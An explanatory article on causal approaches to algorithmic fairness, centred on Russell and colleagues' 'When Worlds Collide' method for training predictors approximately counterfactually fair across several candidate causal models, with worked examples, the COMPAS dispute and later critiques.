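# Chris Russell's "When Worlds Collide" and causal reasoning for algorithmic fairness

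## Counterfactual fairness and the need for a causal model

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how to keep automated predictions from treating people worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Researchers call this characteristic the protected attribute and write it A. Banks use automated predictions to decide on loans, police forces to plan patrols, and courts to set bail. The predictions come from machine learning, software that finds patterns in records of past cases. If those records reflect discrimination, a predictor that fits them well will reproduce it. Deleting A from the data is not enough, because other variables contain information about it. For example, a home address often indicates a person's race.

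In 2017 Chris Russell, Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus and Ricardo Silva published *When Worlds Collide*, a method for training a predictor that is approximately fair under several competing causal models at once. A causal model is an explicit hypothesis about what influences what, and they developed the method because nobody can be sure which model is right. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2018 overview of the field with Loftus as first author, the same four argue that judgements of fairness rest on causal assumptions, which people should therefore state openly. Both papers build on a definition the four had introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), with Kusner as first author.

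### Three statistical criteria and the COMPAS dispute

Most earlier definitions of fairness compare groups. They involve an outcome Y, such as whether a borrower defaults, and a prediction Ŷ of that outcome. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to have the same distribution in every protected group. Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires Ŷ to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same Y. Calibration requires the outcome to occur equally often in every group among people with the same Ŷ.

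Demographic parity is the crudest of these criteria because it requires only that approval rates match across groups. A bank could satisfy it by choosing good borrowers from one group and careless ones from another. It would also rule out a perfect predictor whenever the groups default at different rates. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds partly to avoid both problems.

Equalised odds and calibration came into conflict in a dispute over COMPAS, a score that the company Northpointe sells to American courts as an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica, in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or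 high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. The score therefore violated equalised odds by a wide margin.

Northpointe replied that a given rating meant much the same thing for everybody, and ProPublica's own tables support this. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp went further in their rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluding that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

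The two camps were mostly measuring different things, and a short piece of algebra shows why the measures had to disagree. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote down an identity that holds within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, and PPV is the share of those with a high-risk rating who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk rating, and FNR is the share of reoffenders who get a low one. For a yes-or-no rating, calibration implies equal PPV across groups, and equalised odds means equal FPR and FNR. In the Broward data, p was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If a rating had a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups, the identity implies that its FPR would be about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. No redesign of the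 score can make all three rates equal across groups while the rates of reoffending differ and the score makes mistakes.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores with many levels. Calibration and balanced errors can both hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and even approximately satisfying both requires being close to one of these cases. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a processing error in the data had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, though it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates. The theorem depends on the groups' base rates being different, not on the exact figures.

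None of the three criteria addresses why the groups' reoffending rates differ. "Reoffending" in these data means a new arrest, and if police watch one group more closely, its members will be arrested more often for the same behaviour. A predictor that reproduced such a record perfectly would satisfy both equalised odds and calibration. Loftus and colleagues make this point about parole. Where officers unfairly decide that members of minorities have broken its terms, neither criterion prevents a classifier from preserving the bias.

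Hardt and colleagues had already proved a similar limitation of their own proposal by constructing two situations. In one, the most accurate score looks like profiling because it adds a person's group to an otherwise innocent feature, such as their financial record. In the other, wealth differs between the groups but repayment depends only on wealth, so the most accurate score is wealth itself. With suitably chosen numbers, the joint distribution of outcome, group and score is identical in both situations. Any test that uses only those three quantities must therefore pass both scores or fail both.

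### Computing what would have happened

Telling such cases apart requires a claim about causes, usually expressed in the framework of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. No chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. A structural equation gives the value of a variable as a function of the variables with arrows into it. Some of those inputs are background variables, written U, which are unobserved causes that nothing else in the model influences. A structural causal model consists of the graph, one equation for each observed variable, and a probability distribution for U.

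Take a test score X with the equation X = 2A + U, where A is 0 or 1. Membership of group 1 adds two points to anyone's score, and U covers everything else that goes into it. An applicant has A = 0 and scores X = 5. What would this same applicant have scored with A = 1? An answer to such a question is called a counterfactual, and the model yields it in three steps:

1. Abduction: use what is known about the applicant to work out U. Since 5 = 2 × 0 + U, U = 5.
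2. Action: set A to 1, whatever would normally determine it.
3. Prediction: run the equation again with the same U. The score is 2 × 1 + 5 = 7.

This is a statement about one person rather than about group averages because U stays fixed from the first step to the last. In richer models, the observations often don't fully determine U. Abduction then gives a probability distribution over U, and the last step gives a distribution over scores.

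Auditors can apply the same routine to a predictor that someone else built. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, where income is scaled from 0 to 1. The causal model sets income to 0.5, plus 0.2 for locals, plus a background term. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his background term is 0.2. As an immigrant, he would have had an income of 0.7. The system gives Bob a 20% probability of fraud. The auditor then runs it on the counterfactual Bob and checks whether the probability stays about as low.

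### The definition

Kusner and colleagues turned this comparison into a requirement. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with observed features X = x and protected attribute A = a,

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. The subscript A←a′ means "with A set to a′". In words, the person's prediction would have had the same distribution had their protected attribute been different. Both sides condition on the same real observations, because both describe the same person.

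For the applicant with a score of 5, one predictor might use U, recovered as X − 2A. This is 5 − 0 = 5 in reality and 7 − 2 = 5 in the counterfactual, so any prediction based on U stays the same. Another predictor might leave out A and use only the score, which is 5 in reality and 7 in the counterfactual, so its prediction changes unless it ignores the score altogether. Leaving out A, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, fails here because X already includes the two-point advantage. The fair predictor needs A to remove that advantage. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, calls the two approaches diametrically opposite.

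Counterfactual fairness does not require equal predictions for applicants with equal scores. Suppose a second applicant also scores 5 but has A = 1 and U = 3. The predictor may use U, and if its output rises with U, it will rate the first applicant higher. It is still counterfactually fair because neither applicant's prediction depends on their own A.

Ordinary regression sometimes corrects for the influence of race without being designed to. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone therefore overcharges that group. If the relationships are linear, a regression on both colour and race gives race a weight that exactly cancels its influence on colour, so the result is fair. This fails if race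 also affects the recorded outcome by another route, because the regression then picks up that effect too.

Their general recipe is therefore to use the causal model to infer U for each person from X and A, and then to train the predictor of Y on U and any variables that A does not influence directly or indirectly.

The recipe also offers a reply to the COMPAS dispute. Equalised odds and calibration both measure a predictor against the recorded Y. Kusner and colleagues argue that where A is a cause of Y, the record is part of the problem, and a predictor should target only the part of Y that A does not cause. On that view, the conflict between the two criteria no longer matters, and fairness depends on the causal model instead.

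### Where people disagree about the model

Russell and colleagues illustrate how much room for dispute there is with the example of a university that wants to predict which students will graduate on time, so it can admit them to an honours programme. The university knows each student's race (A), whether they have a job (J), how many hours a week they study (S), and whether earlier students graduated on time (Y). It does not observe motivation (U). In the university's graph, race influences whether a student needs a job, having a job reduces study time, and both study and motivation affect graduation. The university supports the arrow from race to jobs with national statistics showing that 25% of Asian-American full-time students had a job, compared with at least 35% in other groups.

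One dispute is over which arrows exist. A critic might say that race also affects study hours directly, and that a job affects graduation by some route other than study. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job reduces a student's study time by five hours a week, so that S = 20 − 5J + U. The university can add the five hours back for students who work. The corrected figure, S + 5J = 20 + U, contains nothing that race has influenced, so a predictor built on it is counterfactually fair. If the critic is right and race directly reduces some students' study time by a further two hours, the equation becomes S = 20 − 5J − 2A + U. The corrected figure is then 20 − 2A + U, which changes with A, so the predictor is unfair. The critic's other arrow, from jobs to graduation, matters less here because it affects which information is useful for predicting Y, but not which information race influences.

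People who agree on every arrow among the observed variables can still disagree about the hidden ones, specifically about how much of what they observe is signal and how much is noise. Suppose a student studies four hours more than the model predicts for someone with that job status. All four hours might reflect motivation. But if half the variation between such students is chance, the best guess is that motivation accounts for two. Both versions can fit the recorded study hours equally well, yet they assign this student a different U, and so a different "fair" prediction. Even the simple equation in the test-score example involves such a choice. As Silva points out, it assumes that the same error term feeds a person's actual score and their counterfactual score, which no experiment could check.

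The remaining dispute is about values, so more data would not narrow it. A strict meritocrat could accept the university's graph and equations and still hold students responsible for their study hours, whatever the cause of those hours. In the computation, this means keeping S at its real value when A changes, rather than letting S change too. Unadjusted study hours are then a legitimate input. Someone who thinks the programme should correct for disadvantages like needing a job will want S adjusted.

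Each of these positions amounts to a different causal model, and different models generally give different fair predictors. Picking the right model by luck is unlikely, because ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs, as Valério and colleagues note. Even perfect data would not settle the choice, since according to Silva two models can match on everything that observation and experiment could reveal and still imply different fair predictors. The university and its critic can therefore both be correct when they use the same student records but different graphs, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the university's predictor is counterfactually fair.

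## How one predictor can be approximately fair under several causal models

Russell and colleagues look for a predictor that both the university and its critic would accept, even if the two still disagree about the graph. They ask whether one predictor can be fair in every world on a list, where a world is a candidate causal model together with the counterfactuals it implies.

### Why exact fairness leaves almost nothing

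Two worlds are enough to show the difficulty in the test-score example. The first is the earlier model, X = 2A + U. In the second, X = U, so A has no effect on the score. If group 1 really averages two points more, then in the second world the gap comes from an unrecorded cause associated with both group membership and high scores. The scores alone are not enough to determine which world is right.

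A linear predictor has the form f = wX + vA, possibly plus a constant, which cancels out of every comparison below. In the first world, switching A from 0 to 1 also raises X by two, so the prediction changes by 2w + v. In the second world, X does not change, so the prediction changes by v. The gaps between the real and counterfactual predictions are therefore |2w + v| and |v|. Both are zero only if w = v = 0, in which case everyone gets the same prediction.

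Nonlinear predictors do hardly any better. A predictor that is fair in the second world ignores A, and to be fair in the first world as well, it must give scores of 5, 7, 9 and so on the same prediction. If scores are whole numbers, it can still give odd and even scores different predictions, but that distinction is useless, and a third world in which A adds one point would rule it out. Russell and colleagues note that each new world adds constraints, and in the limit only constant predictors satisfy them all.

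The problem is worse when a model gives a probability distribution over someone's counterfactual features, because a single world can then be enough to force a constant prediction. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proves this for decision rules that use recorded features. The argument starts from the applicant with the highest probability of admission. Fairness requires this probability to equal the average probability across everyone the applicant might have been in the other group. An average can equal the maximum only if every value in it does. So if every score was possible for the applicant in the other group, everyone in that group must have this highest probability. The applicant's own group must then match it too, so everyone has the same chance of admission.

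The proof allows two exceptions. One is a counterfactual that shifts everyone's score by the same amount, as in the first world above, where a cutoff of 5 for group 0 and 7 for group 1 is perfectly fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such shifts to be rare in practice. The other is a rule that uses only variables A does not influence. If age were the only such variable in an admissions file, such a rule could consider only age.

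Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018), in *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models*, build on this second option. They combine several experts' causal graphs, remove A and everything downstream of it, and average the experts' predictions from the remaining variables. In their example, two professors, Alice and Bob, score PhD applicants. Alice's model gives a woman 4.72 and an otherwise identical man 2.72, and Bob's gives them 3.34 and 2.84. After the procedure, both applicants get 3.022 from Alice's model and 2.312 from Bob's.

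The result depends heavily on the order of the steps. The example first merges the graphs by majority vote, then removes what gender influences. In Alice's equations, gender influences an applicant's department, which influences their marks. Bob disagrees, so the vote drops the arrow from gender to department, and both department and marks stay in. The scores are fair in the merged graph but not in Alice's world, where a change of gender could change the department. Zennaro and Ivanovska also describe the reverse order, which removes anything that either professor places downstream of gender. This order is exactly fair in both worlds, but it leaves only age and the cover letter, and it would leave nothing in the test-score example.

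### A tolerance for gaps

Russell and colleagues therefore relax the requirement. Where the model determines each counterfactual exactly, a predictor satisfies (ε, 0)-approximate counterfactual fairness if, for every person with features x and attribute a,

|f(x_A←a, a) − f(x_A←a′, a′)| ≤ ε

for every other value a′. Here x_A←a′ stands for the features this person would have had with A set to a′. Where the model gives only a distribution over counterfactuals, (ε, δ)-approximate counterfactual fairness requires

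P(|f(X_A←a, a) − f(X_A←a′, a′)| ≤ ε | X = x, A = a) ≥ 1 − δ.

In words, the prediction changes by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

A positive ε lets the predictor use informative features. In the two-world example, the constraints become |2w + v| ≤ ε and |v| ≤ ε, which allow a slope w of up to ε. The predictor ε(X − A) reaches this limit. It subtracts one point from X for members of group 1, halfway between the two points needed for exact fairness in the first world and the zero needed in the second. It therefore slightly favours group 1 in the first world and group 0 in the second.

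Relaxing fairness slightly can recover a disproportionate share of the accuracy lost to it. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) derived this tradeoff for a single causal model in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. The best predictor under a given tolerance is a blend of the most accurate predictor and the most accurate fair one. An equal blend keeps half the original distance between the groups' predictions but adds only a quarter of the squared error that full fairness would add.

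The parameter δ makes it possible to ignore unlikely counterfactuals. Suppose the benefit of belonging to group 1 varied from person to person, following a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. An applicant with A = 0 and a score of 5 would probably have scored about 7 in group 1, but almost any score is possible. For the predictor w(X − 2A), the gap is w times the distance between this applicant's benefit and 2. That distance has no upper limit, so w must be 0 when δ = 0. With δ = 0.05, w can be up to about 0.5ε, and with δ = 0.5 it can be up to about 1.5ε. But δ = 0.5 gives only a weak guarantee, since it lets the gap exceed ε in half of the counterfactuals.

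When both parameters are zero, the probabilistic definition is slightly stricter than the original. It requires the real and counterfactual predictions to be equal with probability 1, whereas the original requires only that they have the same distribution. Two tosses of a fair coin, for example, have the same distribution but can land differently. Kusner and colleagues had considered the stricter requirement but did not adopt it, partly because it is unclear whether independent noise in a prediction is unfair.

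The difference matters only when chance enters the two sides separately. Generali Lince and colleagues give the example of a distracting neighbour who affects a student's homework. Their counterfactuals keep the student's ability the same but redraw this kind of luck. Two draws almost never match exactly, so a predictor that uses homework would fail the strict version even if A made no difference. But if the real side is simply the student's record, the prediction on that side is a single number, and the counterfactual predictions have the same distribution only if they all equal that number. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, a 2021 paper that replaces causal models with a statistical matching of people across groups, proves that the two requirements coincide in that case.

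Two predictions that differ by no more than ε can also lead to different decisions. The predictor 0.5(X − A) gives an applicant with a score of 5 and A = 0 a prediction of 2.5. In the first world, the same applicant would have got 3 as a member of group 1. That difference is within a tolerance of ε = 0.5, but if the cutoff for admission is 2.75, the applicant is rejected and would have been admitted as a member of group 1.

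### Training the predictor

To find such a predictor, Russell and colleagues add a penalty for unfairness to the usual measure of prediction error. With n people, their method, which they call multi-world fairness, minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ, aᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_a′ max{0, gapᵢⱼ(a′) − ε}

The first term is the average loss ℓ, for instance the squared error. In the second, gapᵢⱼ(a′) is the difference between person i's real prediction and their prediction in world j with A set to a′. A gap within the tolerance adds no penalty, and a larger gap adds a penalty proportional to the excess. λ sets the weight of unfairness relative to error. This penalty is easier to optimise than the more obvious choice, a count of violations, because a count jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat elsewhere, so it gives an optimiser no direction to move in.

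The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit each causal model on the list to the training data.
2. For each person, compute their counterfactual features in every world, for every other value of A. If a model is probabilistic, draw a sample of them and average the penalty over the draws.
3. For each λ in a range of values, train a predictor by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a random batch of people and adjusts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the objective.
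4. Keep the predictor with the smallest λ that meets the fairness constraint. For probabilistic models, pick the λ that delivers the desired δ.

The two-world example can be solved by hand. To use invented numbers, suppose that the outcome to be predicted equals the test score, and that the groups are the same size, with average scores two points apart. Scores within each group have a variance of 1, the loss is squared error, and ε is 0.5.

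| λ | w | v | Gap in first world | Gap in second world | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.625 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 1.25 or more | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

A constant predictor would have an error of 2. The search stops at λ = 1.25, the first value at which both gaps are within the tolerance. Raising λ further changes nothing in this example. Russell and colleagues warn that in larger problems, too large a λ makes the computation unstable and reduces accuracy.

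For linear predictors with a convex loss, gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one. "Linear" here means linear in the weights, so the predictor may be a weighted sum of any fixed functions of X and A, including curved ones. Russell and colleagues mistakenly call the resulting penalty a linear function of the weights. In the second world above, with ε = 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 at v = −1, zero at v = 0 and 0.5 again at v = 1. It is piecewise linear, flat in the middle and rising on both sides. The argument only needs the penalty to be convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its curve never passes below the curve, and this penalty is. Sums of convex functions are convex, so adding the penalty to a convex loss gives an objective in which any local minimum is a global one.

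This guarantee covers gaps in the predictor's linear output, which for logistic regression is the log-odds, not the probability. It does not cover neural networks. For δ above zero, it applies to the penalised objective but not to the search for the most accurate predictor that satisfies (ε, δ), because that search also involves choosing which counterfactuals to leave unprotected, which generally makes the problem non-convex.

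One practical advantage is that this method needs counterfactuals only in training. Kusner and colleagues' earlier method infers U for every new applicant, so users of the predictor must keep running the causal model. Here the trained predictor needs only X and A. But the method doesn't check the gap for new applicants, so their protection depends on how well the training sample represents them.

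Russell and colleagues left the statistical theory of this step to future work, and later work covers only one causal model at a time. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* proves that, with enough data, training a linear predictor with a squared version of the penalty approaches the best achievable trade-off. Generali Lince and colleagues show how to keep unfairness within a chosen limit, with high probability, from a finite sample.

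### Averaging over worlds instead

A Bayesian might prefer to give each world a probability, find the best fair predictor in each, and average the predictors. Russell and colleagues object that the average may be badly unfair in one world, or even in all of them. They add that a regulator may want a bound on the worst case across all viable worlds, which averaging does not provide.

The example supports the first objection. The predictor X − 2A is exactly fair in the first world, and X is exactly fair in the second. If the first world has probability 0.9, the weighted average of the two predictors is X − 1.8A, which has a gap of 0.2 in the first world and 1.8 in the second. If the second world is true, members of group 1 lose 1.8 points for no reason. Scaling the average down until its larger gap equals ε would satisfy the tolerance, but its slope would be only about 0.56ε, compared with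 ε for the jointly trained predictor. Averaging is harmless in Zennaro and Ivanovska's stricter procedure only because each prediction they average is already fair in every world.

Someone who trusts the probabilities could still reasonably object to minimising the worst case. At the same slope of 1, the predictor that does this is X − A, which has a gap of 1 in both worlds. Compared with the average, it raises the gap from 0.2 to 1 in the world that is 90% likely in order to lower it in the world that is 10% likely. Russell and colleagues partly concede this point, suggesting that the penalties be weighted by the models' probabilities when the list of models is very long and each has a probability, but they did not develop the idea.

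Later papers have blurred the distinction. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the ε-tolerance as its working measure of fairness but describes the 2017 method as Bayesian, an approach that *When Worlds Collide* argues against. *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (2023) says the method achieves fairness "with the average of the causal models". This is also inaccurate, but less so, because a sum of penalties is their equally weighted average multiplied by the number of worlds.

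The method is therefore open to a milder version of the objection raised in "When Worlds Collide". The objective can accept a large excess in one world in exchange for accuracy or for small excesses elsewhere. In the row for λ = 1, for example, the second world is within the tolerance and the first is not. The weights also depend on how the list of worlds is written. If the first world appears twice, its gap at λ = 0.5 falls from 1.25 to 0.75, with no new information about test scores. Near-duplicates have much the same effect. Penalising only the worst world for each person would avoid this and would still be convex.

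The check in the last step protects each world. If the final predictor meets the tolerance for everyone in every world, the double counting does no harm, because all the penalties are zero. In their experiments, however, Russell and colleagues accepted a λ once the constraint held for 95% of individuals across both worlds. This adds a third tolerance to ε and δ. The remaining 5% need not be a random selection, and could in principle include every member of a small minority.

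The check also covers only the worlds on the list. The gap for the predictor 0.5(X − A) happens to stay within the tolerance of 0.5 in any world where A adds between zero and two points. But if A adds four points, the gap is 1.5, and neither the training nor the check would reveal it.

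## What the experiments show, and where the candidate models come from

Russell and colleagues tried their method on two real data sets, with two worlds for each. The results show how much accuracy a predictor loses when it is made approximately fair in both worlds, but not whether it is fair in reality, because nobody knows the true causal model behind either data set.

### Law school grades and reoffending

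The first data set comes from a survey of over 20,000 students at 163 American law schools. The task is to predict a student's first-year grade (Y) from their race, their earlier grade-point average (G) and their entrance exam score (L). Russell and colleagues kept only black and white students, because their earlier work had found the largest counterfactual differences between these two groups.

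In both worlds, race influences G, L and Y. The worlds differ in what else does. In the first, each variable has its own independent background term:

G = b_G + w_G A + ε_G

L = b_L + w_L A + ε_L

and likewise for Y. A change of race shifts a student's G and L by fixed amounts, as in the test-score example. In the second world, one hidden variable, the student's knowledge, affects all three, and the rest is chance. This world gives a distribution over counterfactual scores, so it is the only one where δ matters. The two worlds have the same arrows between observed variables and disagree only about the hidden causes. A dispute like the one between the university and its critic, over which arrows exist, doesn't arise.

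Russell and colleagues trained a linear predictor on a random 80% of the data, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged results over five runs. For each ε and δ, they chose λ by the 95% rule described earlier. Under that rule, up to 1,000 of every 20,000 people could be left without the protection that the definition requires for everyone.

The paper reports its results as curves, with no table of numbers. When ε is small, the test error is close to that of a constant predictor. As ε grows, the error falls towards that of the unconstrained predictor, and raising δ changes the trade-off further.

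The second experiment uses ProPublica's data from Broward County to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The inputs are race, age, juvenile felonies and misdemeanours, prior offences, the type of crime and the COMPAS score. Both worlds include two hidden causes, juvenile criminality and adult criminality. One world also has extra arrows, apparently from the defendant's record and current charge to the COMPAS score, but race influences the score in both.

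Here Russell and colleagues compared logistic regression with a three-layer neural network. At small δ, both clearly beat the constant classifier, and they approached the accuracy of the unconstrained classifiers as ε grew. At larger δ, the neural network benefited more from the looser constraint, but the linear model matched it once ε reached 0.13 with δ at 0.5. That is a loose standard, because if ε refers to probabilities, a change of race may move a defendant's predicted risk by 13 percentage points, and by more in half of the counterfactuals. The standard sets no limit for one defendant in twenty.

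Even these guarantees hold only inside the assumed worlds, because the paper uses the same causal models to generate counterfactuals for training and to test fairness. A harder test would have been to leave one world out of training and measure unfairness there, or to simulate data from a known model. The paper also doesn't report how unfair a predictor trained for one world is in the other. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much protection the second world adds, or how much it reduces accuracy.

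### Models from experts and from data

The conference published three anonymous reviews of "When Worlds Collide." One reviewer called the idea an important theoretical advance but wanted to see many more worlds. Another noted that the paper had no baseline for comparison and did not say how to weigh the models against each other.

The remaining reviewer raised the most serious objection. The paper offers fairness "without knowing the true causal model", but the method needs a finite list of fully specified models, including their equations and the distributions of their background variables. People who don't know the true model usually have only data. According to the reviewer, the authors replied that the models could come from experts or from causal discovery algorithms, which search for graphs that fit the data. The reviewer found this "somewhat misleading". Discovery algorithms almost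 never settle on a single graph, and even a single graph would not supply the equations needed to compute counterfactuals.

The reviewer slightly overstates what users have to know in advance. In the experiments, Russell and colleagues chose the form of the equations and then estimated the coefficients from data. But the choice of form matters a great deal. An arrow from A to X could mean that membership of group 1 adds two points to everyone's score or that it adds two points only on average, and the constraint is much harder to meet in the second case.

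Zennaro and Ivanovska's 2018 approach takes the candidate models from experts and pools them as described earlier. They cite a theorem that no rule for merging graphs of three or more variables can satisfy four reasonable properties at once, one of which is that the merged graph never contains a loop. Majority voting, for example, can produce a loop. Suppose one expert believes that income affects health, which affects education. A second believes that health affects education, which affects income, and a third that education affects income, which affects health. Each of the three arrows gets two of the three votes, so the merged graph includes them all and contains a loop. Multi-world fairness avoids this because it never merges the graphs, but it still needs each expert to write down a complete model.

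Many discovery algorithms test which variables become independent once others are held fixed, but several graphs can pass the same tests. Suppose race (A) is associated with exam results (C), but not among people who went to equally good schools (B). The chain A → B → C fits this pattern, as do the reversed chain A ← B ← C and the fork A ← B → C. A predictor that uses exam results can be unfair in the first graph, where race influences them, but is perfectly fair in the other two.

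If we know that nothing else in the data can influence race, only the first graph remains. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, Zuo, Wei and colleagues (2022) found that this assumption is enough to achieve counterfactual fairness as if the whole graph were known. But their approach uses only variables that A does not influence, so it would have no variables to use in the test-score example.

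Valério and colleagues use causal discovery to audit an existing classifier instead of training a new one. They resample the training data 100 times, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and list every graph compatible with the results and with the auditor's background knowledge. For each graph, they then fit linear equations, compute each person's counterfactual features, and calculate the switch rate, which is the share of the classifier's decisions that change. The spread of these rates indicates how much the conclusion depends on the graph.

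The auditors applied this to classifiers trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending without using race. They assumed that race, age and sex do not influence one another and that nothing else influences them, which left 352 graphs. When they changed white defendants to black, an average of 42.2% of the random forest's "will not reoffend" predictions switched to "will reoffend", compared with 28.8% for gradient boosting and 26.5% for logistic regression. In the opposite direction, 37.2%, 28.2% and 39.1% of the "will reoffend" predictions switched, respectively. The 95% intervals were narrow, at 24.5% to 29.1% for the logistic regression's 26.5% and even narrower for the other two. But they cover only disagreement between the graphs, since the auditors assumed no hidden variables and treated each counterfactual as exact.

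A simulation in the same paper shows how much the auditor's assumptions can matter. The data contain a protected attribute A and two features, X₁ and X₂. For the gradient boosting classifier, the share of negative decisions that became positive when A changed from 0 to 1 was as follows:

| Background knowledge | Average switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
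| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |
| No arrow from A to X₂ | 0.187 | 0 to 0.644 |

Valério and colleagues describe the third result as indicating the absence of discrimination with confidence, but the arrow they ruled out is almost certainly real. They generated A by the equivalent of a coin toss, so neither feature can have caused it, and the collapse in the switch rate implies that A and X₁ are directly linked. Because of one false assumption, the analysis therefore found no discrimination in a classifier that would have switched more than half of these decisions, and its interval was narrower than the one under the correct assumption. A narrow interval means that the remaining graphs give similar results, which can happen even when the true graph is not among them.

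Having the true graph on the list isn't sufficient either. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) studied recourse, which is advice on what people who received an unfavourable decision could change to get a better one. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, they looked for advice that works in every candidate graph. In simulations with 20 variables and 20 candidate graphs, including the true one, all the advice succeeded when the researchers supplied the correct equations. When they had to estimate the equations from 128 observations, only 251 of 341 recommendations succeeded. This supports the reviewer's point that a list of graphs specifies much less than a list of models.

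### Causes that nobody recorded

A list of worlds is a poor way to represent doubts about unmeasured confounding, the influence of an unrecorded common cause on two variables, because that influence could have any strength. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues therefore vary the strength continuously in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019). The team included Kusner and Silva, two of the 2017 paper's four authors.

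Their law school example starts from a guessed model in which race influences both GPA and LSAT score, GPA influences LSAT score, and the background terms of the two are independent. They compute each student's background terms from this model and train a predictor on them, which makes the predictor counterfactually fair if the model is right. They then suppose that the background terms have a correlation of p, as they might if family wealth raised both. After refitting the model with this value of p, they generate each student's counterfactual record and give it to the predictor. They measure unfairness as the average squared difference between the real and counterfactual predictions. Since p generally can't be determined from the data, they plot unfairness against it and leave experts to judge which values of p are plausible.

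In the law school data, unfairness jumped as soon as p moved away from zero, rose gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then increased again. Negative correlations produced less unfairness than positive ones. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the initial jump comes from a slight error in the form of the model and the final increase from numerical instability. If so, only the gradual rise in the middle reflects confounding.

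Their other experiment uses a 2014 survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. The predictor estimates an employee's health from their satisfaction with their job, their managers and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute. Three background terms can now be correlated in pairs, so an algorithm searches for the correlations, within a set limit, that make the predictor most unfair. The curve has much the same shape, rising at first, levelling off, and then rising slightly at the end.

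Kilbertus and colleagues report that in both data sets, the fair predictor did better at every level of confounding than two ordinary predictors, one that used race and one that didn't. But they scored the ordinary predictors by a different measure, the average squared difference between their predictions and the fair predictor's for the same real people, which involves no counterfactuals under the confounded model. A constant predictor would score badly on this measure even though it treats everyone identically. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the fair predictor holds up better under confounding.

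The experiments also examine a relatively harmless type of confounding, between G and L. If all the equations were linear, it would make no difference, because changing a student's race would move G and L by the average gaps between the groups, however much of the association between G and L came from a hidden cause. Confounding between race and the scores, which the experiments do not vary, would be more damaging. It occurs in the second world of the test-score example, where the predictor X − 2A is off by two points.

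### Worst cases, weights and ranges

Russell and colleagues combine the candidate models by adding up the penalties from each one, whereas Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, penalises only the worst case, using a smooth approximation.

The candidates in Chikahara's method are adjustment sets rather than full causal models. An adjustment set is a group of variables to control for when estimating the effect of A, so that the estimate excludes associations with other origins. The method first runs a discovery algorithm on clusters of related variables, which requires far fewer statistical tests than finding a graph of all the individual variables. The direction of some arrows in the resulting graph may remain unknown. The correct adjustment set depends on which way the arrows next to A point, so the method lists the possible sets. For each one, it estimates how much the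 distribution of predictions would differ between settings of A, and training reduces the largest of these differences.

This method largely answers the reviewer's objection, because it needs no structural equations and no list of models from experts. But it aims for a weaker form of fairness, called interventional fairness, which requires predictions to have the same distribution whichever value A is set to. This requirement applies to groups, so changing A could still raise some people's predictions and lower others'. The method also assumes that there are no unrecorded common causes.

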